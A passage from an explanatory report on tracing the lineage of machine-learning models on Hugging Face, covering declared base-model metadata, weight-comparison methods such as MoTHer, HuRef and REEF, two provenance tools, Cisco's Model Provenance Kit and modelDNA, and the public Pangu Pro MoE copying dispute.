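| Base model declared | 177 | 172 right, 5 wrong |
| No base model declared | 201 | 79 derived from another model, 122 not |

Declared relations were therefore right 97% of the time. But publishers had declared only 172 of the 251 relations that existed, or 69%. Some had apparently overlooked the field. Google, for example, had not linked its chat model gemma-2b-it to the base model it came from. Others had no suitable option. Hugging Face has no label for a model that was only converted to another file format, so one publisher had listed a converted copy of Qwen3-0.6B as a fine-tune.

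The 69% is probably too high for the site as a whole. The sample contains only popular models, whose publishers have more reason to describe them well. The reviewers also relied on documents and their own knowledge and did not compare weights, so they would have counted a model as independent if its developer had hidden its origin.

Studies of the whole site report larger gaps. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) tries to map how all the models descend from one another, and finds that over 60% of the map is unknown, mainly because uploaders don't name a parent. Hugging Face had labels for only about 400,000 parent-child links among more than 1.5 million models. Bin Adil and Aamir also put the share of models without a documented parent at over 60% in July 2026. More links disappear from the record whenever a publisher deletes a base model.

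*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* reports an earlier count of about 800,000 models on Hugging Face, of which 290,000 had no model card. The researchers had the language model Llama 3 read the other 510,000 cards, and about 35% of them contained nothing useful about the model's origin. Many of the rest named only the original base model and left out the models in between. After reading 500 cards themselves, the researchers estimated that at most 165,000 models, about a fifth of the total, had a card that named the actual parent.

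Studies differ on how many models have a card. Horwitz and colleagues report that over half have none, whereas Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models in the same year. The papers don't explain the difference, but they may treat empty or automatically generated cards differently. Laufer and colleagues also found that child models' cards tend to be shorter than their parents' and more often follow a template, so a model may have a card that contains very little.

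Some models document no parent because their makers trained them from scratch. In Chen and colleagues' sample, only 39% of the models without a declared base turned out to have one. The more than 60% of models that document no parent are therefore not all undeclared copies.

Existing parent declarations also need cleaning before anyone can draw a family tree from them. Some publishers list a model as its own parent, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes removing such entries. The study also kept only one parent for each merged model, which would otherwise appear in several lineages and inflate the counts.

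### Rebuilding a family tree from the weights

If the declarations are missing, the weights may still show how the models are related. The MoTHer method, from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, takes a collection of models of the same design and sorts them into families by how far apart their weights are. It then works out which models in a family are neighbours and which of each pair came first.

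Neighbours are the models with the most similar weights. For each layer, the method takes the straight-line distance between the two models' weights, and then averages over the L layers:

d(u, v) = (‖u₁ − v₁‖ + ‖u₂ − v₂‖ + … + ‖u_L − v_L‖) / L.

In a test family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models in the true tree.

The researchers use another measure for models fine-tuned with LoRA, a popular method that needs little compute. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and adds to each layer a correction made up of a small number of simple patterns. The number of patterns is called the rank. The difference between two LoRA models from the same base also has a low rank, and a lower rank means a closer relation. On a group of LoRA models with varying ranks, the method recovered every link using the rank of the difference, but only 78%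 using the ordinary distance.

To tell which of two neighbours is the parent, the researchers use kurtosis, a standard statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. For weights with mean μ,

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)².

Suppose one model's weights are −4, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 4, and another's are −3, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 3. The first model has a kurtosis of 2.39 and the second 2.06. The researchers found that fine-tuning on a narrow task almost always lowers kurtosis, so the first model would be the parent. They suggest that a network needs some extreme weights to handle large and varied data, and fewer of them for a narrow task. This explanation is only an intuition, but kurtosis was the only one of the four statistics they tried that consistently moved in one direction.

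During broad training on general data, kurtosis goes up instead, so the user has to tell the program which kind of training produced each model. If a developer continues a base model's general training and the user enters this as ordinary fine-tuning, the program will draw the arrow between the two models backwards.

To build the tree, the program scores every possible arrow from one model to another. The score is the distance between the two models, plus a penalty if the arrow conflicts with the direction indicated by kurtosis. The program then chooses the set of arrows with the lowest total score that connects all the models without loops and gives each one except the root a single parent. Computer scientists call this a minimum directed spanning tree.

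In an example with three models, A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 1 apart, and A and C are 2 apart. A has the highest kurtosis and C the lowest, and the penalty is 0.4. The program chooses the chain A → B → C because it has the lowest total, 2. The total is 2.8 for the reverse chain, 2.4 if B is the parent of both others, and 3 if A is.

The researchers tested MoTHer on over 500 models, nearly all of them image models that they had fine-tuned themselves from five public base models. In the four main groups, it correctly identified 83% to 100% of the links between models, including their direction. Compressing the models had little effect on accuracy, which fell by four percentage points when the researchers set 90% of the weights to zero and by less than one point when they quantized half the models.

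The researchers also tested MoTHer on five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose model cards describe the true order. MoTHer got every link right except one, where it made version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling. The researchers had to reverse the kurtosis rule here because each version was a better general model than its parent, not a specialised one.

### Why real families are harder

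MoTHer did much worse when Horwitz and colleagues applied it to three large families of models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They blamed its poor predictions of which of two related models was the parent, and its assumption that every model has only one parent. They then developed a new method with rules based on the habits of people who upload models.

| Family | Guessing the most common parent | MoTHer | New method |
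|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15% | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25% | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 37% | 51% | 85% |

*Share of parent-child links that each method recovered.*

If ten people upload the same base model, all ten copies are equally close to any given fine-tune, so distance can't identify which one the developer used. Quantized copies cause almost the same problem. The new method assumes that neither exact nor quantized copies have children. In the 400,000 labeled links, 99.41% of quantized models had no children, presumably because developers prefer to build on the more accurate original. Without this assumption, accuracy on the Llama family would have been 37% instead of 80%.

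The method also drops kurtosis and uses upload dates to decide which model came first. The parent had the earlier date in 99.73% of the labelled links.

Dates also help to distinguish two patterns that look similar in the weights. A developer may save a model several times during one training run, so that each saved version is the parent of the next. Or the developer may start several runs from the same parent with slightly different settings, which produces siblings. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent, so a program that links nearest neighbours will make one the parent of another. In a single run, versions with more similar weights also have closer dates, which is often not true of siblings. The method checks for this correlation between weights and dates before it picks a parent.

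To get these results, the researchers supplied the correct links for 10% of each family and used the declared parents of merged models where available. The method can't recognise an undeclared merge from its weights, and it doesn't cover distillation. The correct answers came mostly from publishers' declarations, so the scores apply to documented families, although the method is meant for undocumented ones.

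In a small trial, MoTHer correctly identified both parents of every merged model. Each model was made by averaging two unrelated base models and fine-tuning the result. The parents of most merges, however, share a base, which makes them much harder to tell apart.

Upload dates are good evidence only when nobody has a reason to mislead. In a dispute between two developers, they show who published first, but that developer may not have trained first. A company may use a base model privately for months and publish it after someone has already released a copy. Laufer and colleagues also point out that Hugging Face began recording upload dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every earlier model that date.

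The family trees that publishers declare differ by field. In a set of 314,000 models, over 96% of image models were one step from a base model, compared with 55% of language models. More than 5% of language models were at least five steps away. Each extra step is another chance for a publisher to leave out a parent, so the lineage of a language model is likely to have more gaps than that of an image model.

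### Using a relative to find the parent

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell a parent model from its child without dates or knowledge of the training stage. The method compares the two models with a third from the same family, called a witness.

For example, the flat-price model with weights (3, 4) might have two fine-tunes, (4, 4) and (3, 5). The directions from the parent to the fine-tunes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine between them is 0. From the fine-tune (4, 4), the direction to the parent is (−1, 0) and the direction to the other fine-tune is (−1, 1). The cosine between these is 0.71, because the direction to the other fine-tune points partly back towards the parent. The test measures this cosine from both models in a pair and labels the one with the lower value the parent.

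The researchers tested it on 176 language models from 16 families. With one witness, it identified the parent in 95.3% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of the test that compares only the main directions of change found the base model in all 16 families. The correct answers again came from declarations on Hugging Face, and each derived model was treated as a direct child of its family's base model.

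Li and colleagues also worked out when the test should succeed. Let ρ be the cosine between the two fine-tunes' changes, and let λ be the size of the change in the fine-tune under test divided by the size of the change in the witness. The child has the higher value whenever ρ is less than λ/2. If the two changes are the same size, ρ only has to be below 0.5, and it is usually small. If the fine-tune under test has changed a tenth as much as the witness, ρ has to be below 0.05. The test could therefore give the wrong answer when a lightly altered copy is compared with a heavily trained relative. It also requires at least three models already known to be related.

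*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, from November 2026, uses the tasks on which models were trained to infer which model came from which. If one model came directly from another by training on a single task, the two should differ substantially only on that task. If there were steps in between, they should differ on several. The sign of the change shows which model is the parent. One version of the method scores every possible pair and then, like MoTHer, chooses the best tree for the whole family. The method assumes one task per step, which fits controlled experiments better than fine-tunes that mix many kinds of data.

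### Checking labels against the architecture

A model's description may also be wrong about what kind of network it is. Each model on Hugging Face has a configuration file that gives its type, such as Albert, and often its task, such as question answering. *I see models being a whole other thing* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents DARA, a tool that checks these labels against the network itself.

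DARA loads the model, runs a dummy input through it and records which layers feed into which. It then counts how often each pair of connected layers and each combination of layer settings occurs. In one image-captioning model from Salesforce, for example, a normalization layer fed into a linear layer 259 times, and 128 linear layers had 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The researchers collected these counts for 4,108 models and trained a classifier to predict the labels from them. When the prediction differs from the publisher's label, DARA reports a possible error.

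It predicted the model type with 94% accuracy and the other labels with over 70%. A slower version, which treats the sequence of layer names as text, predicted model type with up to 98% accuracy.

These figures measure agreement with the publishers' labels, which may themselves be wrong, so a disagreement could be an error in either the method or the label. If DARA disagreed with 6% of labels across all 1.8 million models in Chen and colleagues' census, there would be about 109,000 cases to check.

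Some disagreements would only reflect different naming habits. Jiang and colleagues asked 108 Hugging Face users which changes call for a new model type or architecture name. The most common answer was a change in how the model is trained, which only 40% chose, while 29% chose a new tokenizer. Meta gave its translation model NLLB a new name because of its tokenizer, but most publishers choose a new name when the architecture changes.

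Jiang and colleagues suggest DARA could also help detect plagiarism. It could narrow the search to models with the same design. But it does not use weight values, so a copied model with a new name and the correct type would pass its check.

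## Two tools that compare weights: Model Provenance Kit and modelDNA

Most lineage methods exist only as research code, so using one on a new model takes time and skill. Two free tools released in 2026 make this easier. Cisco published Model Provenance Kit in April, and Bin Adil and Aamir published modelDNA in July. Given the name of a model on Hugging Face, either tool compares it with a stored set of base models and lists the likely relatives. Cisco's set had about 150 base models at launch, and modelDNA's has 37. Both can also compare any two models the user names.

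### How Cisco's kit compares two models

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* first reads each model's configuration file, which lists settings such as the number of layers and their sizes. According to its documentation, the kit then places each pair of models in one of three tiers. A pair is in tier 1 if the hashes of their architecture settings are identical, and in tier 2 if a looser "family" hash and the dimensions match. In both cases the kit reports a "Confirmed Match" from the configuration alone. All other pairs fall into tier 3, where the verdict depends on the weights.

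For those pairs, the kit calculates five signals. Some use cosine similarity and others use the Pearson correlation, which is the cosine after subtracting each list's own average:

r(a, b) = cos(a − ā, b − b̄).

Cosine similarity and correlation can differ greatly when all the numbers are positive. The lists (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a correlation of −0.5.

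In the table, eᵢ is the embedding layer's row for token i, and ‖eᵢ‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Signal | What the kit calculates for each model | How it compares two models | What the signal survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | Sᵢⱼ = cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) for each pair of selected "anchor" tokens | Correlation of the two sets of Sᵢⱼ | Fine-tuning, reordered hidden units |
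| Embedding norm distribution | ‖eᵢ‖ for every token, sorted into a histogram | Cosine of the histograms | Light fine-tuning, reordered hidden units |
| Norm layer fingerprint | g = (g₁, g₂, …), all normalization weights in one list | Cosine | Fine-tuning |
| Layer energy profile | E = √(w₁² + w₂² + …) for each layer | Correlation of the two series of E | Light fine-tuning, reordered hidden units |
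| Weight-value cosine | A list of numbers for each layer | Average cosine over the layers both models have | Light fine-tuning |

Cisco says that the anchor similarities and the normalization weights survive fine-tuning. The other entries in the last column follow from the formulas. For example, a sum of squares doesn't depend on the order of the weights.

Cisco describes the weight-value cosine in two ways. According to the launch post, it compares the weights in a sample of layers and is close to zero for independent models. The documentation calls it "Weight Vector Correlation" and says it compares a statistical summary of each layer. The difference matters because unrelated layers can easily have similar summaries but almost never have similar weights.

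The normalization signal has a similar weakness, since normalization weights have a high cosine between any two models. This probably raises the scores of unrelated pairs, and may be one reason Cisco's threshold is 0.70 even though unrelated weights have a cosine near zero.

The kit combines the signals s₁ to s₅ into an identity score, a weighted average:

identity = (c₁s₁ + … + c₅s₅) / (c₁ + … + c₅).

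If it can't calculate a signal, for instance because the models have different numbers of layers, it leaves that signal out of both sums. Cisco set the constants c using Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of related and unrelated pairs divided by their typical spread. Signals that separate the two groups better therefore count for more.

The kit also compares tokenizers but leaves the result out of the verdict. Shared vocabulary entries account for three quarters of the tokenizer score, and structural features such as special tokens account for the rest. StableLM and Pythia would score as similar because both use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, although neither model's weights come from the other's.

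In its published test, Cisco counted a score of 0.70 or more as a match. The software instead reports a "Weak Match" between 0.65 and 0.75 and a "High-Confidence Match" above 0.75. A pair that scores 0.68 would therefore count as unrelated in the test, but the software would report it as a weak match.

### Does the same design mean the same origin?

The first stage is hard to justify as proof of lineage. *HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an early study of weight fingerprints, had already shown why. It compared Meta's original LLaMA-7B with ten models derived from it and four models of identical architecture that Meta or other teams had trained from scratch.

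| Compared with LLaMA-7B | Cosine of all weights |
|---|---|
| Ten derived models, including Alpaca and Vicuna | 0.996 to 0.9998 |
| Baichuan | 0.010 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.012 |
| InternLM | 0.012 |
| Llama 2 | 0.015 |

A configuration file can't distinguish the first row from the others. The 21 models that Zhu and colleagues tested also share one architecture, so a rule that treated a shared architecture as proof of shared origin would wrongly link all 141 unrelated pairs among them.

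The rule also conflicts with Cisco's constitution, which says that sharing an architecture does not make two models related and is not sufficient evidence that they are. According to the launch post, the kit moves on to the weights when two models use the same template but may have been trained independently. But a configuration file doesn't record who trained the weights, and under the documented scoring rule an exact match never reaches the second stage.

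Cisco reports that the kit correctly distinguished OpenLLaMA from Llama 2. The two models' configuration files set different maximum text lengths, which may have been enough to send the pair to the second stage. If so, the kit got the right answer because of a setting that has little to do with origin.

The shortcut can still help a company that wants a quick list of the models it has installed. Most language models on Hugging Face are fine-tunes of a few popular bases, so a model with exactly the settings of Llama-3.1-8B is probably derived from it. The shortcut is least reliable in a dispute, where the accused developer may say it used a public design but trained its own weights. The relevant result is then the identity score. Chang and colleagues used only that score when they applied the kit to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, and they treated it as evidence of similarity, not as a probability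 or proof of derivation.

### Four errors in 111 pairs

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. The related pairs included fine-tunes by other organisations, quantized copies, merges, distilled models and models with extended vocabularies. The unrelated pairs included models that share a tokenizer and independent reproductions of popular designs.

The kit misjudged four pairs. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives a precision of 98.1% and a recall of about 95%, which corresponds to three missed relations and one false match. The kit found every ordinary fine-tune and quantized copy, including those another organisation had released under a new name.

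Cisco says that all four errors involved extreme changes to a model's structure. In one case, a 12-layer model was distilled into a four-layer model half as wide. In another, developers rebuilt a model's vocabulary for a specialist field. Such changes explain why the kit would miss a relation, but not why it would match two unrelated models.

The test probably somewhat overstates the kit's accuracy, because Cisco used the same 111 pairs to decide how much each signal should count. A fair test needs pairs that were not used in the design. With only one false match among 56 unrelated pairs, the true false-match rate could still be as high as 8% at 95% confidence, even if the pairs were selected at random. A scan compares one model with many bases, so even the observed rate of 1.8% could produce a false match in many scans.

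### How modelDNA samples a model

Comparing all the weights of two models means downloading both, at about 15 gigabytes each for models with seven billion weights. modelDNA downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that size. A file in the common safetensors format begins with a table that gives the position of every tensor, and Hugging Face's servers let a program request selected parts of a file. modelDNA reads the table and requests only the parts it needs, which takes about two minutes and doesn't require a graphics processor.

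To compare two models, the tool has to sample weights from the same positions in each. It first translates each tensor's name into a standard role, such as "attention query", because developers name the parts of their models differently. It then calculates a starting number from the role and the layer, and uses it to choose 32 blocks of 16,384 weights. The tool therefore samples the same positions in any two tensors with the same role, layer and size.

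Each sample contains 524,288 weights. For unrelated weights, the random error in the cosine similarity is about 1/√524,288, or 0.0014, so sampling hardly affects the comparison.

The tool can also read GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. It fetches the compressed blocks that cover each sample and converts them back into ordinary numbers. The standard conversion to GGUF reorders some attention weights in Llama-type models, so the tool restores the original order first. Otherwise, it would compare weights from different positions.

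The resulting fingerprint takes up about 1.5 megabytes and contains four kinds of signal.

| Signal | What the tool calculates for each model | How it compares two models | What the signal survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread by layer | s = √(average of (w − μ)²) for each type of attention and feed-forward matrix in each layer | Correlation of the two series of s | Fine-tuning, continued general training, merged-in LoRA changes |
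| Normalization vectors | Normalization weights and biases, with their length ‖g‖ in each layer | Cosine | Heavy further training |
| Sampled weights | The weights at the chosen positions, as one list | Cosine | Fine-tuning |
| Singular values | The 32 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₃₂, in every fourth layer | Correlation | Reordered or rotated internal parts |

*μ is the average of the weights in the matrix. The last column follows Bin Adil and Aamir.*

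Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) stretches one direction threefold and another fourfold, so its singular values are 4 and 3. Swapping its rows leaves the singular values unchanged, but the cosine between the old and new matrices is zero. When two models' weights match well both directly and in their singular values, this suggests ordinary fine-tuning. It is unusual for the singular values to match well when the direct match is poor, and the tool reports this as a reason to look more closely.

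In its fast mode, the tool estimates the singular values from a band of 192 rows, while a slower mode uses the full matrix. Reordering the rows would put different rows in the band, so the estimate is less stable than the exact values.

### From four signals to a verdict

modelDNA averages the comparisons of each kind and turns the four averages x₁ to x₄ into a probability with a standard formula, logistic regression:

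p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + c₄x₄)).

Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the constants on artificial models they generated themselves. They required the weights c₁ to c₄ to be zero or greater, so a closer match can never lower the probability.

When modelDNA can't calculate a signal, it fills in the average value for unrelated pairs. This pulls the result towards "unrelated" and makes an accusation less likely, although Bin Adil and Aamir write that it keeps a missing signal from counting as evidence in either direction. Cisco's kit leaves missing signals out of its identity score, so if three signals are 0.8 and the other two are missing, the score is still 0.8.

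modelDNA names a parent if the probability is 0.90 or more, and classifies the model as an exact copy, a quantized copy, a fine-tune or a more heavily trained descendant. If the model strongly matches two different families, the verdict is "likely merge", and a separate function can estimate how much each parent contributed. Between 0.50 and 0.90, the tool abstains and reports that the evidence points to a family but is inconclusive. It also abstains if two bases from one family score within 0.03 of each other. The remaining verdicts are "no match" and "insufficient".

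The tool prints the range of scores for unrelated pairs next to each result. Readers need this range because even unrelated models can have seemingly high correlations. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for the spread-by-layer signal in such models. The tool warns of a contradiction only if a publisher has named a parent and the weights strongly suggest a different one, so an empty base-model field doesn't trigger a warning.

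### Thirteen parents out of thirteen

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models from six families, comparing each with the same eight candidate bases. They took the correct answers from the publishing organisations' reports and release notes rather than the base-model field on Hugging Face, because the tool is meant to check that field.

Two of the 15 were known hard cases and were scored separately. For each of the other 13, the tool ranked the right parent first, with a probability of at least 0.94. These included community fine-tunes, official chat versions, two models with long further training on code, and a merge. None of the 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90, and the highest scored 0.66.

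The report states that no pair in the test fell between 0.50 and 0.90, but 0.66 is inside that range. The tool would therefore have abstained on at least one unrelated pair instead of rejecting it. A user could take "same family, unresolved" as a hint that the models are related, even though it isn't a positive match.

The tool can also find the right parent but describe the relationship wrongly. Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b is a fine-tune of Llama-2-7b, but the tool labeled it a quantized copy because its weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the original and use a different number format, which looks like rounding. For the merge, AlphaMonarch-7B, the tool identified only the family because all the models merged into it came from Mistral-7B.

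One of the two hard cases was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool reported "no match" and noted the different layer counts. Bin Adil and Aamir describe this as the expected result, but a user who reads only the verdict would conclude that SOLAR has no known parent. The other hard case was a quantized copy in GPTQ, a packed format. The tool abstained, although it ranked the true parent first on the signals it could calculate.

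This evaluation is cleaner than Cisco's because the fitting and the main test used different models, but it is just as small. If the true rate of false matches were 2.8%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 107 independent pairs (0.972¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, the tool would produce about one false match on average each time it compared a model with all 37 bases. By the same calculation, a tool with a true success rate of 79% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 answers right. The real uncertainty is larger because the 107 pairs reuse a small number of models, so they are not independent.

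Nearly all the models in both tests come from publishers who openly named their sources. The results are good evidence that the tools recognise ordinary fine-tunes of well-known bases, which are most of what a company is likely to download. They are much weaker evidence that the tools can trace models whose makers want to conceal the origin. Bin Adil and Aamir advise users to trust the rankings and verdicts more than the exact probabilities.

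### The research behind the signals

modelDNA takes its comparison of sampled weights from *HuRef*. Besides measuring how close derived models stay to their base, Zeng and colleagues tested whether a developer could move a model away from its base without damaging it. They repeated the fine-tuning that produced Alpaca but added a penalty for similarity to LLaMA. When the cosine had fallen to 0.97, the average score on eight standard tests had dropped from 62.5 to 40.3. At 0.87 it was 33.4, which is close to guessing.

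They concluded that it is very hard to move a model far from its base without losing its abilities. Llemma is a counterexample, since it works despite its low cosine similarity with Llama 2, but few people who copy a model would pay for that much extra training. The experiment shows that a short, cheap fine-tune with this penalty damages the model, but it doesn't show that every working descendant stays close to its base.

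*HuRef* also contains a fingerprint that doesn't depend on the order of a model's internal parts. It multiplies together pairs of matrices that work in sequence, so that any reordering between them cancels out:

Mₐ = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ, M_b = X W_V W_O Xᵀ, M_f = X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ.

Here W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the four attention matrices, W₁ and W₂ are the two feed-forward matrices, and X contains the embeddings of 4,096 rare tokens, which change least during further training. The cosine similarity between these products and LLaMA's was between 0.91 and 0.9995 for the derived models and at most 0.03 for the separately trained ones. Among the derived models, the two with added Chinese vocabulary had the lowest values. The method then turns the products into a picture of a dog, so that people can quickly see whether two models share a base.

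For REEF, Zhang and colleagues run the same m inputs through both models and record the activations in tables X and Y, with one row per input. They then calculate the centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y)), where HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (m − 1)².

K_X = XXᵀ is a table of how similar the first model's activations are for each pair of inputs, and K_Y is the same table for the second model. H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, so CKA is the cosine between the two centred tables. Both tables are m × m whatever the size of the models, so REEF can compare Llama-2-7b, which has 4,096 activations per layer, with pruned versions that have 2,560 or 2,048. Unrelated models can still get high scores, as Tang and colleagues found.

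*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) matches up the parts of two models' weight matrices, then compares them using a corrected version of CKA. The paper reports no errors on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, a somewhat larger test than those of the two tools. Each comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

### Exact p-values

A score such as 0.70 has a meaning only in relation to other pairs that someone has measured. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by using shuffled copies of the tested model as the comparison group. If k of T shuffled copies match the other model at least as well as the original does, then, ignoring ties,

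p = (1 + k) / (T + 1).

With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01. Someone who compares thousands of pairs needs a smaller p, which would take many more shuffles.

The researchers therefore developed a faster test. For each hidden unit in one model, it finds the most similar unit in the other, using every unit once. It then measures how well the matched positions agree, with Spearman's rank correlation:

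r = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + d_h²) / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its match's position. Suppose a layer has four units. If they match units 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, every d is zero and r is 1, as one would expect after fine-tuning. If they match units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and r is 0. Real layers have thousands of units, so a close agreement in order is practically impossible by chance. The test calculates a p-value for each layer and combines them.

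The researchers used this test on Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral. Its p-value against Llama-2-70B was below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Two other models of the same design, Llama-3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

The p-values are exact if the training method treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. Only one of the two models has to meet this condition, so a developer who checks a suspect model against their own can rely on a low p-value without trusting the suspect's publisher. This guarantee is stronger than either tool's because it doesn't depend on a benchmark, but it applies only to false accusations. A high p-value doesn't prove that two models are independent.

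### Same series or same weights?

Model developers often release several sizes of a model under one name, trained separately by similar methods. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, developed a method that distinguishes such relatives from both unrelated models and models that share a base. They tested it on more than 110 pairs. Their first measure, called Trace, is

t(W) = √(tr(WᵀW)) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²).

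They calculate t for each type of matrix in each layer and correlate the two models' sequences of values. If one model has more layers, they stretch the shorter sequence to the same length. Models with a shared base scored close to 1, different sizes from one series scored lower, and independent models scored lowest. Pairs that mixed Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations from the same company, averaged 0.48, which is higher than independent models but lower than different sizes from one series.

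This measure, t, is the same quantity as the energy in Cisco's layer energy profile, because the sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared weights. It is also nearly proportional to the spread that modelDNA measures, since weights average close to zero. The methods include different matrices and combine them differently, but all of them measure how the size of the weights changes from layer to layer.

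If two separately trained sizes of Qwen2.5 have similar profiles, a similar profile can come from a shared training recipe rather than shared weights. Cisco's constitution counts different sizes of one series as independent, so under its definition a high score on this signal alone could be a false positive. modelDNA's benchmark doesn't test for this, because all its unrelated pairs come from different families. Signals that compare the weights themselves are a better guide to whether two models share weights. Chen, Shang and Liu criticise *AWM* for scoring different sizes of one series as low as independent models, but a low score is correct when the question is whether weights were copied.

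Their second measure compares models already known to share a base. For each matrix, it takes the 256 most important directions in each model, U and V, and calculates the singular values of UᵀV, which are the cosines of the angles between the two sets. The score averages the three smallest, so it reflects the directions that training has turned the most.

| Base model | Derived model | Trace | Alignment of directions |
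|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned on 10% of the Alpaca data | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned on all the Alpaca data | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Official chat version | 0.997 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Official chat version | 0.998 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-4B | Official chat version | 0.998 | 0.208 |

Trace barely distinguishes these models, while the second measure falls with more training. Two models can be related despite a low alignment, as the Qwen3 pair shows. Once another test has established the link, the measure can help estimate how much a developer changed the base model.

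### Changed shapes, new vocabularies and distillation

Most of the two tools' signals compare a part of one model with the same part of another. If a developer removes or adds layers, layer 10 in the new model may correspond to layer 15 in the old one. If the developer changes the width, the matrices no longer have the same shape, and neither a cosine of all the weights nor modelDNA's matched samples will work. Cisco's anchor similarities can still be calculated, but one signal out of five may not be enough.

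Replacing most of a model's vocabulary weakens two of Cisco's five signals, which come from the embedding layer. Many rows of that layer are then new and carry no trace of the base model, even if the rest of the network has changed little. Adding a few tokens weakens these signals much less because the old rows remain.

Comparing weights pair by pair can still work on such models if they contain inherited weights, although Cisco calls its errors on them fundamental limits of the method. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other. In the feed-forward part of most language models, two matrices called "gate" and "up" feed the same hidden units. The test matches the units of the two models once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, then checks whether the two matchings agree. They should agree if the models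 share weights, even if the units differ in order or number.

With this test, the researchers identified which layers of Llama-3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The test still worked when they replaced one feed-forward layer at a time with a newly trained one. Its results are not provably exact p-values, but they behaved like p-values on 141 independent pairs. The test runs text through both models and compares many pairs of layers, so it takes more computation than a quick scan.

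Comparing weights can't detect distillation if the student model starts from random weights. Some students start with a few of the teacher's layers, and a comparison can find those. Cisco's benchmark counts distilled models as related, but the kit can do well on them only where some inherited weights or similar structure remain. For other students, an examiner has to compare the models' outputs.

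Deliberate disguise can also defeat some fingerprints, including ones that their inventors had considered robust.

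## Pangu Pro MoE and Solar Open, two disputed accusations

Accusers have already used two of these tools' signals as evidence in public disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI used the spread of weights in each layer to accuse Huawei of building a model on one of Alibaba's. In January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, a South Korean start-up, used normalization weights to accuse another start-up, Upstage, of fine-tuning a Chinese model. Huawei and Upstage both said they had trained their models from scratch. Sionic AI later revised its conclusion, but the dispute over Huawei's model is still open.

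### HonestAGI's evidence

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE and its weights on 30 June 2025. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which a layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. On 4 July HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, in which Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argue that Huawei "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B to make Pangu Pro MoE. To upcycle an ordinary model, a developer typically copies its feed-forward layers to make the experts, keeps its attention layers and trains the result further. The paper lists six names and gives "Honest AGI Community" as the only institution.

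The method applies the spread-by-layer comparison that modelDNA later adopted to the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output). This gives each model four curves, with one value per layer, and the score for two models is the correlation between their curves.

The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models, and most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

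They also examined models with a known parent. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct had almost the same curves as Llama-3.1-70B, and the curves of two community fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B stayed close to their base model's. The most relevant control was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba openly upcycled from a model with 1.8 billion weights. Its attention curves were also very similar to its parent's.

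Upcycling should leave traces in the feed-forward layers too, so the group compared those. Pangu's curves were again very close to Qwen2.5-14B's, whereas the curves of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B, another Alibaba model, differed substantially from each other.

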